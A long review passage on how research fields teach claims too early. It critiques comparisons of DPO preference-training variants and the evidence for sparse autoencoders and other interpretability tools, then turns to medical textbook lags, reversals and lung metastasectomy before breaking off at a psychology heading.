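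The paper's title also understates the differences in its results. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise methods, which compare the two answers with each other. The other four are pointwise methods, which raise the score of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one separately. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise methods scored between 26.8% and 28.3% on AlpacaEval 2, and the pointwise methods between 20.8% and 23.2%. If the labels were assigned at random, the four pairwise methods would take the top four places once in 70 times. The same split appeared on a Mistral model, but on the 3-billion-parameter model the differences were small and mixed. The team suspects that pointwise methods waste capacity on pairs the model has already learned, which would matter most on tasks of moderate difficulty.

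Methods within the pairwise group also differed. On Mistral, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO 15.9%, well outside the margins of error. According to the 2026 version, every method did about as well as DPO or worse after tuning, which fits most of the results. One exception is the 8-billion-parameter model, where ORPO won 28.6% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons and DPO 23.7%, although the lead fell to 1.4 points after the adjustment for length.

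In a preliminary experiment in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), models trained with IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat models trained with DPO at writing product reviews in a user's style. The rest of the paper uses plain DPO.

Judging by Li's summaries, earlier comparisons were narrower. In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, and Ivison and colleagues separated the effects of data, training procedure and loss, but each study covered only two or three algorithms. Spangher and colleagues (2025) ranked 17 algorithms over 3,500 runs, far more than any other study here, but they used a single model size, so they could not have seen the ranking change as models grow, which is Li's most striking claim.

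### Li's 240 runs

Li wrote software that implements 51 training algorithms in the same framework, so that differences between codebases don't affect comparisons. The study used about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 models. Besides testing DPO variants, it compared eight algorithms at up to four model sizes, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The models trained on school mathematics, with preference pairs built from their own answers. The study took about 235 hours of processor time and cost around $705, which shows that a useful comparison can be cheap.

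Li ranks model size as the most important factor, worth about 50 points, followed by the general approach to training at about 10, collecting fresh answers during training at about 9, and the choice of loss function at about 1. Li advises practitioners to "use vanilla DPO", though in the same list Li recommends SimPO for models of 7 billion parameters or more.

That exception comes from the reversal between sizes. The table gives GSM8K accuracy under the strict marking rule and the looser one, which accepts answers in the wrong format.

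| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under the strict rule, the order at 7 billion parameters is almost the opposite of the order at 1.5 billion. Under the looser rule, SimPO drops from first place to fourth, four points behind DPO. Li attributes the reversal largely to formatting but still recommends SimPO at 7 billion. The recommendation rests on a two-point lead from effectively one run per method, because Li had fixed the fault in the random seeds only for the smaller models. With 1,319 test questions, a two-point gap could be due to chance even if training had no randomness.

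Part of the reversal survives. SFT was the best of these five methods on the small model and the worst on the large one under both rules, and DPO rose from fourth place to second or first. Rankings on small models therefore seem a poor guide to rankings on larger ones. But the large models were trained with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it adjusts only a small set of added parameters, while the small ones were trained in full. Li found that this made little difference at 3 billion parameters but lacked the resources to check at 7 billion.

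At 3 billion parameters, SFT raised the model's accuracy from 10.7% to about 18% under the strict rule but lowered it from 62.9% to 44.3% under the looser one. The looser score fell slightly further after DPO and SimPO. A reader of the main table would think that training had helped. Some of the 50 points that Li credits to model size are also due to formatting, since the strict scores at this size were so low.

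### What the design could detect

None of the nineteen variants beat DPO by a statistically significant margin. The importance of this result depends on how small a difference the test could detect. Li states that five seeds gave an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but the study's own figures do not support this.

DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If a variant's scores vary as much, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of 2.27 × √(2/5), or 1.44 points. With so few runs, the observed difference must be about 4.3 standard errors, or 6.2 points, to pass a significance threshold of 0.0026. A variant with a true advantage of 6.2 points would pass only about half the time, and it would need a true advantage of about 7.8 points to pass four times out of five. A variant one point better than DPO would have had less than a 1% chance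 of passing.

Plain DPO came twelfth of the twenty methods. ORPO's average lead was 4.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 6.9 points when considered alone. Because this was the largest lead in nineteen comparisons, luck probably contributed to it. Apparent ties are also uncertain. KTO finished 0.7 points ahead of DPO, but the interval runs from about 2.5 points behind to 3.9 ahead.

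The strict threshold is a reasonable protection against variants that win by chance when nobody has a prior reason to expect a particular one to win, but here there was such a reason. Meng and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that preference training often lowers mathematics scores, perhaps because it fails to keep the preferred answer likely, and that adding a term that supports that answer can help. ORPO and DPO-Positive (DPOP), which both have such a term, finished first and second in Li's sweep, with leads of 4.1 and 3.9 points. A new experiment that tested only this prediction would not need to divide its threshold by nineteen. It might well find a real gain on mathematics, and possibly none on anything else.

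Li also reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended training with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, which suggests that the five runs were copies. Identical models should have given identical answers, because Li had them always choose the most likely next token, yet every method's results have a standard deviation above zero. Perhaps the losses come from runs before the repair and the accuracies from runs after it, but Li does not explain the discrepancy. If some of the spread isn't variation between training runs, the p-values and the calculation above are unreliable.

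The one-point estimate for the loss function has a similar weakness. It is close to the 1.2-point spread Li reports for DPO, IPO and KTO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but that spread matches the scores from before the seeds were repaired. With working seeds, the spread was 3.2 points, and all three IPO runs scored higher than all three DPO runs. In the full sweep, the averages ranged from 38.2% to 53.9%.

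SimPO is at the bottom of that range, and Li ran it with a low β of 0.1. Li describes the variants' settings as published defaults, but Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5, and PyTorch, a widely used software library, has a default of 2.0. Dividing the margin γ by β gives the lead in average log-probability per token that the preferred answer needs to meet the margin. In Meng and colleagues' four set-ups, this ratio ran from 0.12 to 0.8, so the preferred answer had to be about 1.1 to 2.2 times as likely per token as the rejected one. With γ at 0.5, Li's ratio was 5, so the preferred answer had to be 148 times as likely. Hardly any pair could reach that, so the loss would keep widening the gap in pairs the model had already learned.

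Gorbatovski and colleagues tried several values of β for SimPO, including 0.1, and got their best results at 0.5 and 1.0. Li's finding that SimPO is significantly worse than DPO is therefore mainly evidence about SimPO with poor settings. But the settings can't be the whole explanation, since SimPO did well with the same settings on the largest model under the strict rule.

### Is "the variants don't matter" also premature?

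Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO because the returns from changing the loss are negligible. Using plain DPO is good advice, since no variant has beaten it reliably across different groups, models and tasks, many people know how to tune it, and a newcomer who starts with it is unlikely to lose much. But the study was far too small to establish that the returns are negligible. Li compares the result with the audit of generative adversarial networks, whose conclusion also went a little further than the data.

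The exceptions also differ from study to study. Gorbatovski and colleagues found a gap of several points between pairwise and pointwise losses on larger models. In Li's sweep of a small model, the pointwise method Cal-DPO scored higher than DPO. Meng and colleagues found that ORPO did much better than DPO on mathematics in one set-up and worse in another. The best loss could depend on the task and the starting model, or the differences could be mostly noise and tuning. Nobody has yet run the experiments that would distinguish these explanations.

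A course that replaced "each variant fixes a failure of DPO" with "the variants make no difference" would therefore swap one unsettled claim for another. The new claim is less harmful because it saves students from chasing small gains, but it appeals for the same reasons as the old one, being simple and having a large-looking study behind it. Lambert's wording, "far less than the base model and the data", is safer because it compares two effects without setting either to zero. The available numbers support it, at least for the starting model and data taken together.

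Testing the stronger claim on a small model would be inexpensive. With the variation Li observed, detecting a one-point difference between DPO and each of nineteen variants would take about 150 runs of each method, or roughly 3,000 in all. Training and evaluating them would cost around $5,000 at Li's prices. Someone would have to tune each method properly first, and the result would apply only to one model of 1.5 billion parameters and one kind of mathematics problem.

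## Sparse autoencoders and other interpretability tools

Researchers who compare DPO with SimPO argue about tuning and benchmarks, but they agree that the better method produces better answers. Interpretability researchers agree less about how to judge their tools. They want to know what a model is computing, but they have no known correct answers to check their results against, and a tool that is useless for one purpose may still describe the model correctly. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are among the most popular of these tools, and courses had taught them for about a year before anyone published a broad comparison with simpler methods.

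### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model reads. A single activation is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores each concept as a direction, or pattern across many activations.

Researchers train an SAE to find those directions. The activations h go in. An encoder turns them into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from the few entries that remain:

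z = σ(Wh + c) and ĥ = Dz + b.

The function σ sets small values to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training adjusts W, c, D and b to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises each active feature. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give this formula for Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models. The SAEs they used had about 131,000 features, with only ten or so active at a time. Other designs penalise the total strength of the features instead of their number, or keep only the strongest few.

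Suppose a layer has only two activations and an SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0) for legal text, (0, 1) for French and (0.6, 0.8) for French legal text. Let b be zero, and suppose a French contract produces the activations (2.92, 4.06).

| Active features | Reconstruction error | Loss if λ = 0.1 | Loss if λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.01 | 25.01 | 25.01 |
| French legal text (5) | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.015 |
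| Legal text (2.92) and French (4.06) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.010 |

With the smaller λ, the two separate features give the lowest loss. With the larger λ, the combined feature does, so "French" stays off even though the text is French. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, warns against taking an inactive feature as a sign that the information is missing. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations almost perfectly, and the loss gives no reason to think that either matches the model's own concepts.

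Real features come without names, so a language model usually reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short label. Researchers can also steer a model by changing z to z′ and adding D(z′ − z) to the activations. In the example, switching off "French legal text" would leave (−0.08, 0.06), the small part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct.

### From first results to coursework

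Jørgensen and Hansen credit the basic design of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to lecture notes that Andrew Ng wrote in 2011. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, from September 2023, was one of the first papers to apply the design to language models. Anthropic published its own results a month later. The work grew quickly in 2024. Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope. In a progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals.

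Courses began teaching SAEs before the larger demonstrations. ARENA, a programme that trains people for technical AI safety research, ran its third round in the first quarter of 2024. Callum McDougall wrote SAE exercises for it and had already revised them by 20 December 2023, about three months after the first paper. In *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)*, students train SAEs on a toy network and then explore one trained on a real language model. One of that SAE's features responds to an opening bracket after code for the web framework Django, and predicts the word "django".

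According to Jones, most of BlueDot's participants in March 2024 enjoyed browsing SAE features and the course's other new activities, and those who complained about the SAE exercise found its interface confusing. By October 2024, McDougall had greatly expanded the ARENA material. The new version of *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders* taught students to load published SAEs, trace connections between features, train their own SAEs and read the usual training metrics.

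The toy exercise is a good exemplar in Kuhn's sense. The network has learned five features, the student's SAE eventually recovers all five, and anyone who has built the SAE understands how the method works. The student already knows the five features, so they can check the SAE's output against them. Nobody can make that check on a real language model, but a student could easily trust the SAE's results there just as much.

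Researchers did discuss the method's faults during this period. In the workshop talk *Sparse Autoencoders*, Nanda (2024) assessed the evidence and the biggest problems. But few people had tested whether SAEs did anything useful that simpler tools couldn't do.

### Tests against simpler methods

In early 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues) tested how well different methods detect concepts in text and steer a model's answers towards them. It used 500 concepts from Gemma Scope's feature labels for each of four layers across two Gemma models. For the detection test, a language model wrote passages with and without each concept. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In the steering test, the method had to work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for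 the concept, for relevance and for fluency, and a zero on any of these made the overall score zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

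The difference in means is one of the simplest such methods. Researchers average the activations on passages that contain the concept, subtract the average on passages that don't, and use the result as the concept's direction.

The SAE's poor detection score seems to come mostly from its labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that automatic labels, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas, were partly to blame for the SAE's results. When they ignored the label and picked whichever feature best fitted the training examples, using the same 144 examples per concept that the supervised methods received, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words worked as well, so even the improved score is weak evidence in the SAE's favor. Better selection didn't help with steering, where the difference in means and most other methods that edit activations directly also fell far behind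 prompting.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They expected sparse autoencoder features to help most when data was poor, so they also tried very small or unbalanced training sets, wrong labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts.

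Kantamneni and colleagues' main comparison avoids the selection effect that inflates many results in method papers. An imaginary practitioner has a "quiver" of five standard methods, picks the best one for each task on validation data, and then tests it on separate data. The researchers repeated this with SAE probes added to the quiver. Under normal conditions, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also brought no average gain when training sets were small or unbalanced. With wrong labels or changed texts, validation data would have misled the practitioner, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

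The same researchers had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they were "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared whenever they tried hard enough to find a strong baseline.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for harmful help, a task with obvious safety value. They used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 from other sources for testing, including harmful requests disguised in ways the probes had never seen. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but, for instance, only asked the model to repeat it in capitals. An ordinary linear probe, which can use all the activations, was nearly perfect. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about twenty features could, but it did clearly worse on the new examples. Training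 the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and this probe did worse on the new examples too. The SAE had apparently lost information needed for the task. After this and the other negative results, the team gave SAE research lower priority. It kept SAEs as a tool but judged that the field had probably invested too much in them.

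All three studies relied mainly on Gemma Scope, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on two of them. A weakness specific to those SAEs could explain part of the pattern, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results with different SAEs on a Llama model. The results are also more credible in one way, because Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and Nanda had helped build Gemma Scope and were publishing evidence against their own work.

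### Random networks and planted features

Even if simpler tools do better on practical tasks, SAEs might still be worth having for the features themselves. The usual evidence for the features was that people, or language models standing in for them, could describe each one well enough to predict when it would be active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran that test on SAEs trained on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on SAEs trained on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored their automatic descriptions.

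In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In the smaller models, the random networks scored lower, which agrees with Anthropic's 2023 finding that such scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced every token with fresh random noise, and the scores fell to near chance.

A random network still passes on some information about which word is in its input, so an SAE can find a feature for that word and a language model can label it easily. But features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The study therefore shows that a high average score is poor evidence of learned concepts, but it does not show that SAEs fail to find any.

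*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known, as in the ARENA exercise. The SAEs recovered 9% of those features. The conference version specifies that three of the four SAE designs recovered 7% to 9%, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can evidently reconstruct data well even when most of its features are wrong.

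The percentage of true features recovered depends heavily on the set-up. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test with 128 true features, where one common design recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 features active and 23.4% when it kept 50. Nobody knows which of these cases a real language model resembles.

### What would count as success

Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four things people may mean when they call an SAE successful. It may recover the true features, have features that people can describe accurately, reveal what the model computes, or help with a task. An SAE can do one of these without the others. Changing a model's answer by editing a feature doesn't prove that the model normally uses that feature. In one counterexample they discuss, the edit works by activating a pathway that is dormant in the unedited model.

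Features that are easier to describe are also not necessarily more useful. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang et al. (2026) found that among the features best suited to steering, the correlation between interpretability and usefulness disappeared or even became negative.

The negative results haven't settled the argument over SAEs, though a large, fair comparison could settle one about DPO variants. If SimPO produced worse answers than DPO across many models and tasks, there would be little reason to prefer it. Smith and colleagues point out that when an SAE fails to find a feature for harmful intent, it may have missed a concept that the model has, or the model may have no such single concept. In the second case, the SAE is working properly and the ordinary probe is combining many concepts into a useful mixture. Testing SAEs on more tasks of the same kind wouldn't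 show which explanation is right.

A defender of SAEs can exploit this by changing the goal after each failure. Defenders' replies should be judged by whether they lead to new tests, and some do. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that AxBench had used bad labels. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best-supported pairs for each forum. With these labels, SAEs steered about as well on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench, though still less well than prompting.

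That comparison somewhat favors the SAE. LoRA was tested on AxBench's own concepts, and prompting also improved with the simpler Stack Exchange labels, so LoRA might have improved too. The method also starts from features that match some tag, whereas a practitioner usually starts from a concept and needs the SAE to have a feature for it. Still, the study shows that some features have the effects their labels suggest, which AxBench's average had hidden. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than for products.

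Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a broader defence of SAEs in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. In AxBench and the probing studies, researchers already knew which concept they wanted, so they could collect examples and train a probe. When researchers don't know what to look for, an SAE can give them a list of candidates. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs to look for unsuspected concepts that bias a model's outputs or predict patients' health.

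In their own project, for example, Smith and colleagues saw from SAE features that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets, and they cleaned the data before running their tests. The cleaning may even have helped the ordinary probes, which could otherwise have learned to rely on the same differences. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also expose problems of this kind. Claims about discovery therefore need baselines as much as claims about detection do, and they are harder to test because nobody has a list of what there was to discover.

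SAEs have also had a few successes with known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work in which SAE features helped remove bias from a classifier. They also cite a study in which switching off features stopped a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code) more effectively than the baselines did when labelled data was scarce. Smith and colleagues considered the second case rather contrived, because an SAE probably captures such a simple concept easily.

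By late 2026, researchers were still working on SAEs but had not confirmed the early hopes for them. The newsletter *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* calls the turn against them "an overcorrection". Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* described them as a valuable tool and introduced a new variant. The October survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues reports a benchmark for controlling which language a model answers in, where a difference-in-means method scored 84.5 and an SAE-based method scored 42.3, although the two edited different layers. The survey recommends that people who already know what they want to detect start with a well-tuned probe. It considers SAEs more attractive when people can reuse one set of features for discovery or across many questions. This advice is sensible on present evidence, but it gives SAEs a much smaller role than making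 models generally understandable.

### How teaching responded

Courses kept teaching SAEs after the 2025 tests. In October 2025, Hussein, Raval and colleagues introduced them as "gaining recognition" in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, a teaching page from Google, and promised to explain how to steer a model with them. Nanda co-authored both this page and the DeepMind report.

ARENA still covered SAEs in January 2026, in the same week as linear probes. The topic list doesn't show whether participants learned how the two compare, but they could have asked the week's three guest speakers, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda, who were all co-authors of the DeepMind report. Northeastern's class assigned the random-network result that same month, while MAIA's 2026 course left the best-known SAE papers out of its core readings.

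### Saliency maps and latent knowledge

The test on random networks follows an earlier one, which Heap and colleagues cite. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. The maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed. They could look convincing because they traced the edges of objects in the image, which doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Plain gradient maps and a method called Grad-CAM passed the test.

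A method for finding a language model's "latent knowledge" met a similar objection. Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), hoping to learn what a model takes to be true even when its answers are false. They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The loss was

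(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one answer is right. The second prevents the probe from giving every answer a probability of 0.5. Nobody has to supply the right answers. On average, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that many properties besides truth satisfy this loss. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe has zero loss if it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds and the reverse when it doesn't. When they added one of two irrelevant words to the texts at random, the probe often learned to tell the words apart instead of finding the right answers. The original accuracy figures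 could therefore be correct without showing that the method selects for knowledge.

The teaching history of these two methods is much less clear than that of SAEs. Neither appears in ARENA's summary of its interpretability topics for January 2026. One late list doesn't show whether courses taught the methods before the challenges appeared, or whether those courses later added the challenges, so neither case shows how quickly courses respond to criticism.

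## The same pattern in medicine, psychology and statistics

Alignment courses are only a few years old, too new to show how long a mistaken claim survives once students have learned it. Medicine and psychology have relied on textbooks for generations, and researchers have counted what those books recommend. The counts help distinguish the fault of teaching a practice before anyone has tested it properly from that of continuing to teach it after the tests have turned out badly. Statistics textbooks may have made a stranger mistake by merging two rival methods into a procedure that neither side had proposed.

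### Heart-attack drugs in the textbooks

Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992), in *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials*, collected the randomised trials of treatments meant to keep heart-attack patients alive. They read all editions of the general medical textbooks in English, along with review articles, and noted what the experts advised. They used cumulative meta-analysis, which recalculates the pooled result after each new trial, to find the year in which the trials of a treatment first added up to a statistically significant effect. They could then see how long the experts took to recommend it.

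Streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, is the clearest example. A companion paper by the same group, Lau, Antman and colleagues' *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (1992), pooled the eight trials finished by 1973, which had 2,432 patients. The odds ratio for death was 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.92. At that ratio, if 15 in every 100 patients would have died without the drug, between 11 and 12 would have died with it. Researchers later ran 25 more trials with 34,542 patients, which narrowed the interval but hardly changed the estimate.

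According to the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, fewer than half of the experts recommended clot-dissolving drugs, even for selected patients, until 13 years after pooled trials could have shown that the drugs worked. Counting from 1973, that was about 1986.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1959 | Trials of intravenous streptokinase begin |
| 1973 | Eight trials, if pooled, show a significant reduction in deaths |
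| 1982 | A published systematic review reports fewer deaths with clot-dissolving drugs |
| 1986 | An Italian trial with 11,712 patients reports; around this time most experts begin to recommend the drugs |
| 1987 | The *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still describes the benefits as not established |
| 1988 | A second very large trial, with 17,187 patients, agrees with the earlier ones |

The 13-year figure is a little unfair to the experts. Hardly any doctor knew how to pool trials in 1973, and the word "meta-analysis" dates from 1976. Testing the pooled result after every new trial also makes a significant result by chance more likely. The experts seem to have changed their minds at about the time of the first very large trial, so perhaps they were waiting for one. They have less excuse over antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, which most reviewers did not recommend for routine use until 1986,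 six years after someone published a meta-analysis supporting the drugs.

Several of the same experts also kept recommending drugs that had no effect on deaths or might have caused some. In the pooled trials, patients given one class of drug for irregular heartbeat died significantly more often. A lecturer could easily have gone on teaching those drugs, because a drug that steadies the heart sounds like what a heart-attack patient needs. People can go on believing explanations like this after the results no longer support them, as they did in metric learning.

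In 1995, Iain Chalmers, a founder of the movement for systematic reviews, told a House of Lords committee about the *Oxford Textbook* entry. *The Sunday Times* then ran the front-page headline "Hundreds killed by doctors relying on outdated manuals", and the textbook's editors defended traditional textbooks in *The Lancet*. The headline went well beyond the findings of Antman and colleagues, who had measured what experts wrote, not what doctors did. Chalmers co-wrote the James Lind Library's account, and his co-author handled the 1992 paper as a journal editor, so neither is a neutral witness. But nobody seems to have disputed that the textbooks lagged behind the trial evidence, and the finding helped make the case for the Cochrane Collaboration, founded in 1993 to write systematic reviews and keep them up to date. By 2009, according to the James Lind Library, neither Cochrane nor anyone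 else had worked out how to keep them current.

Waiting for more evidence, the obvious way to avoid premature teaching, can also do harm, as streptokinase shows. An author who refused to recommend the drug until every doubt had gone would have looked careful but been wrong for more than a decade.

### Practices that trials overturned

Doctors also adopt treatments too early, and learn this only when a later study compares the established practice with doing less and finds no benefit. Researchers call this a medical reversal. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) looked for reversals in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017.

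| Randomised trials | Number |
|---|---|
| All trials of a medical practice | 3,017 |
| New practice | 1,373 |
| Established practice, positive or inconclusive result | 1,229 |
| Established practice, no better than the alternative | 415 |
| Reversals left after removing 19 that systematic reviews contradicted | 396 |

The paper reports its 396 reversals as 13% of all trials. But only trials of established practices can find a reversal, and 396 is about 24% of the 1,644 trials of that kind. That share can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt and leading journals favor surprising results. In specialist cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

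Some medical practices spread from one group of patients to another without a new test. Compression stockings became popular for preventing blood clots after a trial published in 2000, and national guidelines came to recommend them for stroke patients, although hardly anyone had tested them in that group. When researchers did, 10.0% of patients with long stockings had a clot in a deep vein, compared with 10.5% of those without, and 5% had an adverse event, compared with 1%. Doctors had similarly prescribed ordinary antidepressants to people with Alzheimer's disease before a trial found that the drugs worked no better than a placebo in those patients.

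Other examples are weaker than the word "reversal" suggests. One trial of a sleeping pill had 46 participants. Another trial followed about 161,000 women to test whether yearly mammograms from the age of 40 prevented deaths from breast cancer. The screened women had a 17% lower death rate from the disease, with a confidence interval from 34% lower to 4% higher. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted this as a reversal because it was not statistically significant. That uncertainty is a good reason not to teach screening at that age as proven, but the result is also compatible with a useful effect. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive about 109. The other 78 had no systematic review.

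### Lung surgery for bowel cancer

When bowel cancer spreads to the lungs, surgeons can sometimes cut out the new tumours. By 2006 they had published at least 51 follow-up studies covering 3,504 patients, and 30% to 50% of them were alive five years after the operation. None of the studies had a control group. Surgeons credited the operation because they assumed almost nobody would have lived that long without it. In 2004, Britain's guideline body, NICE, said that surgery for cancer confined to the liver or lung could raise five-year survival from "close to zero to over 30%". The one paper it cited had no information about lung surgery.

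In *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (2014), the surgeon Tom Treasure explains how such figures can mislead. He imagines 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have a cancer so slow that they will live for years whatever anyone does. Surgeons choose 100 patients to operate on, preferring people with few tumours and a long gap since the first operation. They have usually watched the scans for some time and ruled out anyone who is getting worse quickly. If their 100 include the 50, half of the patients they operate on will survive, even if the operation does nothing.

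Treasure and colleagues also used real data from a London cancer registry. They selected patients whose cancers had been at similar stages to those in two surgical studies and who were still alive after three years, about when surgeons usually operate. The model predicted five-year survival of 55% and 50%, against 40% and 41% in the surgical studies. The comparison is rough because they matched patients on the stage of the original cancer and not on whether it had reached the lungs.

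*Clinical reports of pulmonary metastasectomy for colorectal cancer* (Fiorentino, Vasilakis and Treasure, 2011) mapped how the 51 studies cited earlier work. The supporters cited one another heavily. Only two of the 51 studies cited Torkel Åberg, a Swedish surgeon who had pointed out in 1980 that no control data supported the assumption about untreated patients. Fourteen cited a 1944 lecture by the American surgeon Alfred Blalock. He had described removing a whole lung, mainly to show that surgeons could now do it. The tumour happened to have spread from the bowel, and he reported no outcome beyond recovery from the operation.

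Fiorentino and colleagues attribute the neglect of Åberg, whose titles any literature search would have found, to bias. But their evidence about Blalock suggests a more innocent explanation. No search would have led anyone to Blalock's lecture, so those who cited it probably copied the reference from earlier papers, and people who copy references will miss a critic whom nobody cites. As with the diet reviews that relied on the Oslo trial, we can't tell from the citations which explanation is right.

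Treasure then led a randomised trial, PulMiCC. Milosevic, Edwards and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Pulmonary Metastasectomy in Colorectal Cancer*, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Surgery | Monitoring without surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 46 | 47 |
| Median survival | 3.5 years (3.1 to 6.6) | 3.8 years (3.1 to 4.6) |
| Alive after five years | 36.4% (21.3% to 53.0%) | 29.6% (15.3% to 45.7%) |

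The trial needed 300 patients but enrolled only 93 in six years, too few to show whether the operation helps. The results are consistent with anything from a 44% lower death rate after surgery to a 56% higher one. Doctors also entered only patients they were unsure about operating on, so the result may not apply to those they considered the best candidates. But the trial was large enough to refute the assumption that had made the operation look so good, because nearly 30% of the patients without surgery lived five years. Milosevic and colleagues calculate that if the true figures had been 5% without surgery and 40% with it, a trial of 40 patients, which could have been run decades earlier, would have had an 83% chance of showing the difference.

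Belief in the operation had made it harder to test. Milosevic and colleagues blame this belief for the poor recruitment. *The Pulmonary Metastasectomy in Colorectal Cancer cohort study* reports that a 2017 editorial in a surgical journal called the operation "a pillar of modern thoracic surgery". Surgeons who removed tumours from the liver had written in 1994 that a trial would be unethical.

The trial's result has not changed practice much. In September 2026, *The Relationship Between Primary Colorectal Cancer Tumour Characteristics and Patient Outcomes* still described surgery as the treatment doctors most often consider for these patients. Li and Lyu (2026), in *Beyond survival after pulmonary metastasectomy*, read the trial as showing neither that the operation fails nor that the two approaches are equal. Surgeons may therefore be right to keep offering the operation, but their textbooks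 would be wrong to keep crediting it with 30% to 50% survival.

### Famous experiments in psychology

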